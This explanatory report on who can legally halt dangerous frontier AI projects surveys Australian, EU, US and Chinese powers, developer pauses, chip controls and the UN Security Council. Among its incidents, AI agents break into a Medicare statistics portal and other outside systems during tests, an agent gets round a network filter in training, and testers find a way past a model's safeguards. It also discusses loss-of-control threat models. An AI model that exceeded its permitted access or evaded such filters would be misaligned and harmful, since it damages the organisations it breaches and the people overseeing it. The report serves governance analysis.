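# Who has the authority to stop a dangerous AI project, and how that authority could be shared between states

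## What it means to intervene in an AI project, and why authority is in question

The authority to stop a dangerous AI project is the legal right to make an AI developer halt or limit its work. National governments hold most of that authority, each within its own borders, and developers can stop their own work whenever they choose. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Those models could harm people anywhere. No international body has a specific mandate to stop such a project, though the UN Security Council has broad powers over threats to peace, and several groups have drafted treaties that would create one.

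An incident in Australia in June 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had set an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by itself, with tools such as a web browser. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found that it could send commands to the server through the page for public reports, with no account or password. It read parts of the non-public program files and left a small test file behind. The break-in happened at four or five in the morning of 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in California, according to emails and messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare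 breach* (2026) arranges hour by hour. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security staff had a record of the incident by 12 August. They reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in to apologise. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed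 that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

### What Australia could have ordered

If ministers in Canberra had learned of the agent on the day and wanted it shut down, it is hard to see what order they could have given. Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models", Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Ministers could not even require anyone to tell them about the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

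Criminal law was a doubtful tool. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. The Associated Press, relayed in Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), left the point open. That is the safer reading, because no court has ruled and the federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. An offence of unauthorised access normally requires that the accused meant to get in and knew it had no right to, which is hard to apply when a company's software does something the company did not intend. Even a conviction would punish a past act without switching off the model.

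Stopping the project from another country was harder still. A state may pass laws about conduct abroad that harms people at home, but it may not send officials to enforce those laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out that rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and it still holds. An Australian stop order to a data centre in the United States would therefore need an American court or agency to enforce it. The United States was the host state here, the state on whose territory or under whose law a project runs.

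The Australian government did have bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in what would be some of Australia's largest data centres, which were awaiting government clearance (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). Both companies also wanted exemptions from copyright law, which the government had refused. Such pressure can work on a company that wants something from the country, but it works slowly, and the US government had already objected to several of Australia's technology laws.

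In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had commissioned after the breach. He announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents or for refusing independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Much of this is less firm than the headlines suggest. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme, and the government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027. Even a strong law would be effective mainly because the companies want to do business in Australia.

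### The steps of intervention

An intervention is any outside act that halts, limits or disables an AI project. Interventions vary widely in force, and the list below runs from the mildest to the most severe.

1. A demand for information. A government requires the developer to hand over test results or incident records, or to let inspectors examine a model. Work can continue, so this is a limit only in a thin sense, but the later steps depend on it.
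2. A suspension order. A court, minister or regulator tells the developer to stop training a model or to withdraw it from use, on pain of fines or prosecution.
3. Denial of chips or power. An export authority refuses a licence for the hardware, or a planning authority or utility refuses the electricity.
4. Sanctions. States freeze assets or cut off trade and finance, aiming at the developer or at its host state. The project itself can keep running while the pressure builds on the people able to end it.
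5. Seizure. Police or soldiers take physical control of the data centre, the chips or the stored model.
6. Sabotage. An agency secretly damages the project, for example by corrupting its software or disabling its cooling.
7. A strike. Armed forces openly attack the data centre, or the power station or chip factory that it depends on.

The severity of an intervention is a poor guide to how much it will set a project back. A refusal to sell chips could delay a project by years, while a clumsy act of sabotage might delay it by only a week. An intervention's legal status depends on who carries it out and where. Seizing a data centre in Texas is law enforcement if federal agents do it under a warrant, but an invasion if foreign soldiers do it.

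### What a frontier project needs

Nearly every item on that list works by taking away something physical. A frontier project needs thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house and cool them, a great deal of electricity, and a fairly small number of people who know how to use it all. The chips are the scarcest part. American firms design most of the advanced ones, factories in Taiwan make most of those, and the factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company. So a few governments, not including Australia's, could deny chips to almost anyone.

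According to Information Age, OpenAI's search for other incidents like the Medicare one used about 7,000 dedicated chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day, just to reread old records.

Developers use this equipment to train models and then to run them for customers. During training, the chips process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Training a frontier model uses a large cluster for weeks or months, which makes it conspicuous and gives outsiders time to act. The finished weights are a computer file that a thief can copy, a developer can publish, and a much smaller set of chips can run. Once the weights have spread, seizing equipment or files may no longer stop people from using the model.

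The Medicare agent was an internal model that OpenAI was still evaluating, without the usual safeguards of a public product, so it did not fit neatly into either development or deployment. A law that applied only when a company puts a model on the market would not have covered it. Albanese's proposed regulator would oversee security during both stages, which closes that gap in principle, at least for companies within its reach.

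Lawmakers who want to catch a project during training need a way to say which projects count. The usual answer is a FLOP threshold: a limit stated as the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model (FLOP stands for floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶.

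An inspector can reach a similar figure from outside by counting chips and days. Suppose each of the 7,000 chips in OpenAI's review can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. These are round figures, roughly right for recent hardware. The cluster would then perform 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and would pass the European threshold in about 41 days and the Californian one in about 413.

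A FLOP threshold is attractive because people can apply it without understanding the model. This is also its weakness, because the number of training operations is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. The threshold can therefore identify projects that deserve a closer look, but it cannot show that any of them is dangerous.

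### Authority, capacity and legitimacy

Authority is the legal right to stop a project, capacity is the means to do it, and legitimacy is a good claim to be the one who decides. An actor can have any one of these without the others, but people who ask whether someone "can" stop a project often confuse them.

A ransomware gang that could lock up a data centre's computers has the capacity to stop a project there, but it has no legal right to do so, and no one has reason to accept its judgement. Authority without capacity or legitimacy is stranger but easy to imagine. If the Australian parliament passed an act that let a minister suspend any training run on Earth, Australian courts could recognise the minister's right, but the minister could not enforce an order in California, and the Americans subject to it would have had no say in the act. The nearest example of legitimacy alone is probably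 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Its origin gives many states some reason to listen to it. It can publish findings, but it cannot order anyone to stop or force them to.

OpenAI has the right and the means to shut down its own models. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September 2026 that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments must shape them. In the meeting's sharpest disagreement, reported by the Indian Express, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the council and similar bodies should share good practice and not pursue a "global regulatory scheme". Altman was thus disclaiming the sole right to decide, while the US government was refusing to give international bodies any share of it.

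### Four functions of a decision to stop

Stopping a project takes four steps. Someone has to establish that the danger exists (finding), choose what to do about it (decision), carry it out (execution), and judge afterwards whether the intervention was justified (review).

American aviation already divides the work this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft, the airlines then park the planes, and a court can hear a challenge to the order. Each body has something the others lack, whether technical skill, legal power, physical control or distance from the original decision. The separation also guards against abuse. An investigator who could ground a fleet might slant the evidence towards the outcome it wanted, and an agency that reviews its own order will tend to uphold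 it. The case for separation is even stronger between states, because the state with the best intelligence about a rival's AI project may also gain the most from stopping it.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI performed nearly all of the first three functions itself. Its staff found the breach, decided when and whom to tell, and changed the company's testing procedures, while Services Australia confirmed the weakness in the portal and began repairing it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon telling the hearing that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Only review took place largely outside the company, in parliament and in a government inquiry. The inquiry's *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered whether existing offences and penalties were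 sufficient. The government published the inquiry's recommendations but not the full report, which Albanese said was withheld for national security reasons.

Splitting authority between bodies slows intervention, because each body has to persuade the next. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office hearing of it. The delay did no known damage, but it might have if the danger had developed faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics.

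### What people mean by a dangerous project

The government described the Medicare breach as minor. People who want a power to stop AI projects are worried about much larger harms. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) name four: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a harmful regime becomes permanent. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI.

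Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Barnett and Scher think this would happen by default if superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, were built soon, and that human extinction would probably follow. Misuse includes weapons uplift, where a model gives someone the help they lacked to make, for example, a biological weapon. The fear of war is largely that AI might give one state a decisive military lead, enough to overpower its rivals, and that the rivals might attack before that happened.

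Experts still disagree about how likely any of this is. The Medicare agent shows a current system getting round a barrier it met, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of unintended behaviour by its agents. This is good evidence that developers do not fully control their current agents, but weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would escape control for good. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his warning conditional on the technology being badly managed. Barnett and Scher themselves accept that there may be no consensus yet on the need for a halt.

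They also grade several possible futures by risk, based on their own analysis. They rate a race by the United States to dominate AI as high risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. They rate a coordinated halt as low risk for everything except lock-in, which they rate as medium. Even people who want the power to stop AI see some danger in how its holders might use it.

The kind of danger alleged also affects who would agree to a stop. If a project threatens to escape everyone's control, it endangers its host state as much as any other, so the host has its own reason to act. If the danger is that a model would help people build weapons, narrower measures are possible, such as guarding the weights or restricting who may use the model. Agreement is hardest when the project could give its host a decisive military lead, because the host wants that lead and will see its rivals' demand for a stop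 as a demand to give it up.

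## What national governments and developers can already stop

Until states agree on who may stop a dangerous AI project, the decision falls to national governments and developers. Governments can already keep a model off their markets and withhold the chips that a foreign project needs. Far fewer of their powers apply while a developer is training a model or testing it in-house. The Medicare agent came from that stage, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them in July 2026.

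### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and has been able to penalise developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties, as Arab 48 explains. If the Commission suspects that a developer has not met its duties, it can take four steps.

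1. Request information (Article 91). The Commission demands documents, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). The AI Office tests the model itself, either because the answers were inadequate or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission is building secure test environments for this work, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
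3. Require measures (Article 93). The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. Fine (Article 101). A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million.

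Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall lacks this condition and is subject only to the general requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect evidence in proportion to the measure, so a recall without an evaluation would be legally risky. Although the article describes the Commission as "requesting" measures, a developer that refuses can be fined. Like Australia, the Commission cannot enforce an order in the United States, so it depends on the developer wanting to keep its European customers. The EU's Court of Justice, a separate body, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

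The Commission has so far publicly taken only the first step, requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the news became official, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about it on LinkedIn that weekend. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, while an unstated number of developers received questions about safety and security, so reports that Brussels was questioning more than 30 companies about safety may be inaccurate. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers asked about safety, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests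 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

The EU's AI Act almost certainly does not cover a model that a company trains in Texas, uses only internally and never offers in Europe. The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its definition of such a model excludes models in research and development before that point, and a separate clause exempts testing and development before release. Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab 48 reports. That is true to the extent that a developer that means to sell a model in Europe has to assess its risks during training, and the Commission can ask about that work once the model is on sale. But the Commission cannot order a model withdrawn from the EU market if it never goes on sale there.

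The summer's break-ins fall somewhere between these cases, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them, according to Bot Mutiny. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes only if they do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that breaks into other organisations' computers is no longer purely internal. This argument is reasonable, but a preamble can only guide how a law is interpreted and cannot extend it. The four articles also do not expressly let the Commission stop a training run. It would have to classify the halt as a risk-reduction measure, which it has never tried.

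### Three American statutes and a training run in Texas

No federal statute lets an American agency halt a training run because the model might be dangerous. To stop one, officials would have to adapt a law written for another purpose. In one hypothetical case, the company in Texas owns its building and chips, employs only citizens and permanent residents, and has no foreign customers for the new model. Halfway through training, a test version escapes its isolated environment, and the company decides to continue training.

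The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A dangerous model built by Americans in Texas meets neither condition. The president could cite the risk of foreign spies stealing the weights, but that would be a reason to guard the project rather than stop it. The statute also bars controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it arguable that an AI model and its answers qualify.

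The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mostly a law for getting things made. It lets the president prioritise defence contracts and allocate scarce materials and facilities. In theory, he could stop the run by assigning the company's chips or electricity to a military task. He would have to show that they were needed for national defence, and a judge might suspect a pretext. The act has been more useful for finding out what developers are doing. President Joe Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that made them report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

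Export-control law comes closest. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The Texas company does neither, so it could carry on. If a third of its researchers were foreign nationals, however, Commerce could forbid them to handle the weights without a licence, and losing them overnight might force the company to stop. The order would restrict who may see the technology, even if Commerce issued it to end the run.

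Ordinary law offers a little more authority. If the escaped model had broken into somebody's computers, a prosecutor could ask a judge for a warrant to seize servers as evidence, though a prosecution would face the same difficulty over intent as in Australia. If a president sent in federal marshals without a statute authorizing it, the steel-seizure case of 1952 would be a precedent against him. In that case, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

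### How Washington took Claude Fable 5 off the market

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control to take two AI models off the market worldwide. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter that barred every foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

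Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it went further than the letter required and switched the models off for everybody, including Americans.

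The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a working cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described tests in which several weaker models found the same software flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese developer's model that a letter to Anthropic could not restrict. If that result is right, the suspension removed very little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so outsiders could repeat the tests.

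The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a notice that lets Commerce privately impose a licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the tool familiar but the breadth of the order unprecedented. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review essay highlights two provisions that Commerce cited in it, a section of the 2018 act on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence users. The regulation is a poor match for a ban on all foreigners worldwide, because it covers only users in a defined set of countries such as Russia and China.

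The harder legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all, since the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce could reply that a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained. The regulations already exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover it.

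A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended before any court settled the matter. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

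Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process "grounded in technical facts". The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to work out what it was accused of. Officials can also restrict a launch without sending a letter. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said he did not mind the testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

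The Fable 5 order is the clearest evidence that the US government can quickly stop people from using a frontier model. The order left Anthropic free to keep training its next model, however, at least with its American staff.

### State laws, an accord and a pile of bills

US states have so far concentrated on disclosure. Under California's 2025 law, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, tell the state about risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives California information about in-house models that the EU arguably lacks, but no power to order a halt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would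 have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature removed that clause. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bans a particular use, offering AI as a therapist. This approach works for a chatbot with a known purpose but is hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their tools from getting into other people's systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord appears to have no legal force, and an auditor who found something alarming could not order a company to stop.

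Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the announcement set out no oversight powers and that nothing published at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on risks and the proper federal role, and will look at how agencies could use their existing powers to respond to incidents. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

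Several bills in Congress would give the government power to stop dangerous AI projects. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and leaves out incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced, and it probably would not cover the Medicare agent either.

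The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a chip that achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which lies between the European and Californian thresholds. As chips become cheaper to rent, $100 million buys more training, so more powerful models fall below the limit.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. It would pause training runs above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. On the same assumptions, a training run of that size costs only about $17 million, so the pause would cover many projects far below the frontier.

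None of these bills is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats would need roughly 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The accord was still voluntary in early December (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

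### China

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees the internet. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Article 21 lets the authorities warn a company, order it to correct a fault, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious, provided no other law sets a penalty. Article 20 lets the administration have a foreign service blocked inside China if it breaks the rules. China's Cybersecurity Law adds heavier penalties, including closing a business and revoking its licences.

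These rules have much the same gap as the European ones. The Interim Measures do not apply to a company or institute that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and they contain no FLOP threshold. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in-house without breaking any of these rules. The drafters were also more concerned with information and public order than with loss of control over AI.

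Beijing could probably do more than its written rules provide for. In July 2021 the administration opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, stopped it from registering new users the same day, and two days later ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi could not register new users until January 2023. Few Chinese companies would resist a similar instruction to stop a training run, whatever its legal basis. Other states would have no way to ask for such an instruction, and might never learn that Beijing had given one.

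### Developers' own pauses

Developers have the most power over their own projects, because they can stop training as well as sales. They used this power several times in 2026, after incidents they had caused. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After some of its models broke into three outside organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

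OpenAI halted some work again in September, after an agent in a training run got round a network filter on the 20th and questioned an outside chatbot. The company ended that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

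The companies announced these pauses as their own decisions and set their own conditions for ending them. Nobody else could have stopped the September run as fast, but outsiders cannot judge whether a pause was long enough or whether the repair worked. OpenAI has one internal check with some legal backing, a safety committee that is part of the organisation it supervises. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted when the company restructured in October 2025, this committee of the parent nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

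Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, pledged to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But if every developer accepts this argument, none will stop in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The pauses later that year show that Anthropic and OpenAI will still interrupt their work after an embarrassing failure, but they are weaker evidence of what either would do if stopping meant losing the lead permanently.

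### Chips as a power over foreign projects

The United States can also slow projects abroad by withholding chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in another country, such as Taiwan, with American software or equipment can need the same licence even if it never passes through the United States. Two American allies, the Netherlands and Japan, license exports of chip-making equipment, and the Dutch government has never let the equipment maker ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

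A licence officer looks at the buyer's country, owners and intended use, so the officer can refuse a licence without finding that a particular project is dangerous. Refusals work slowly because they reduce the number of chips a project will have in a year or two but don't affect the chips it already has.

The rules have become looser and more complicated. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users with links to China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran, according to the Federal Register. Buyers that rent out computing power also face limits on where they may send the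 weights of models trained on the chips, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single cluster of them would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals therefore overstate what China has received, but they show that the government was prepared to supply, under conditions, the chips on which this power depends.

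Chinese companies have also found ways to use chips they could not buy at home. Some may have obtained advanced chips without the necessary licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). Commerce responded on 31 May with guidance that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever the chips are going. This requirement dated from 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes, but some buyers had apparently overlooked it. Other developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres and used them from China, a loophole that an interim rule of 16 November 2026 addresses. A week later Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that officials had investigated for suspected smuggling.

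Blacklisted companies can also get around the controls by trading through new subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it, which would have made this harder. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). Chip controls may well be the strongest power any state has over a foreign AI project. But a government that relaxes them in return for trade concessions will find it harder to persuade others that the controls exist for everyone's safety.

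| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | Suspected breach or systemic risk | European Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | Sale or supply of a model in the EU | Models never placed on the EU market; probably training itself |
| US export-control letter | A claimed national-security risk from foreign access | Commerce Department | Foreign access, and in practice all access if a company cannot sort its users | Training at home by American staff; similar models from other developers |
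| US emergency economic powers | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source | President | Transactions that involve foreign interests | A purely domestic project |
| Defense Production Act | A national-defence need | President | Indirectly, a project whose chips or power the state reallocates | Most projects, unless the defence need is genuine |
| California and New York laws | Size of the model and developer; a safety incident | State officials and courts | Nothing directly; they can require reports and seek penalties | Any project whose developer discloses what the law requires |
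| White House Accord | A company's own promise | The companies | Whatever a signatory chooses to stop | Companies that did not sign, and signatories that change their minds |
| China's Interim Measures | A serious breach, or refusal to correct a fault | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Public services in China, including foreign ones | In-house models, at least on paper |
| Developer's own pause | The company's judgement, often after an incident | Management or board | Training, testing and release | Rivals' projects; weights already published |
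| Chip export controls | Buyer's country, ownership or intended use | Commerce Department, with Dutch and Japanese controls on machinery | Future supply of chips to foreign projects | Chips already delivered, smuggled or made in China; some rented computing |

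## The UN Security Council's powers and the veto

A government can slow a foreign AI project by withholding chips, but unlike the UN Security Council, it cannot order the host state to stop the project. The Council's fifteen members may impose duties on every UN member state, including the great majority that have no seat, and may authorise force against a state that defies them. Nothing in these powers excludes AI. In the cases that matter most, the obstacle is passing a resolution.

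### From a threat to an order

Suppose a company is training a model that, according to the company's own tests, could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the host state refuses to act. To intervene under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A project that has not yet hurt anyone can qualify only as a threat to the peace, but the Council can find such a threat even if the host state has broken no law.

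The Council can then call on the host to suspend the training run while members study the evidence (Article 40). Article 41 goes further and allows measures short of force. The Council could ban all states from selling the host chips, freeze the developer's assets, or cut the country's communications, which today would include its internet cables. The article's list of measures is not exhaustive. The Council used Article 41 to create the criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains, so it could presumably create an AI inspectorate too. Article 42 lets the Council authorise a blockade or an air strike if it considers that milder measures have failed, or that they would fail if tried.

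Under Article 25, members of the United Nations agree to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution generally binds states if it uses the word "decides", but not if it uses "urges". The duty falls on states, not companies, so the host state would have to turn a stop order into an order under its own law. That could be difficult in the United States, because the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president enforce Council sanctions only in dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. Like the emergency-powers act, it does not cover a purely domestic training run in Texas.

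The Council has no troops of its own. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements under Article 43 to provide them, but no state ever did. Carrying out the Council's decisions therefore depends on governments that are willing to fight, or at least to enforce an embargo.

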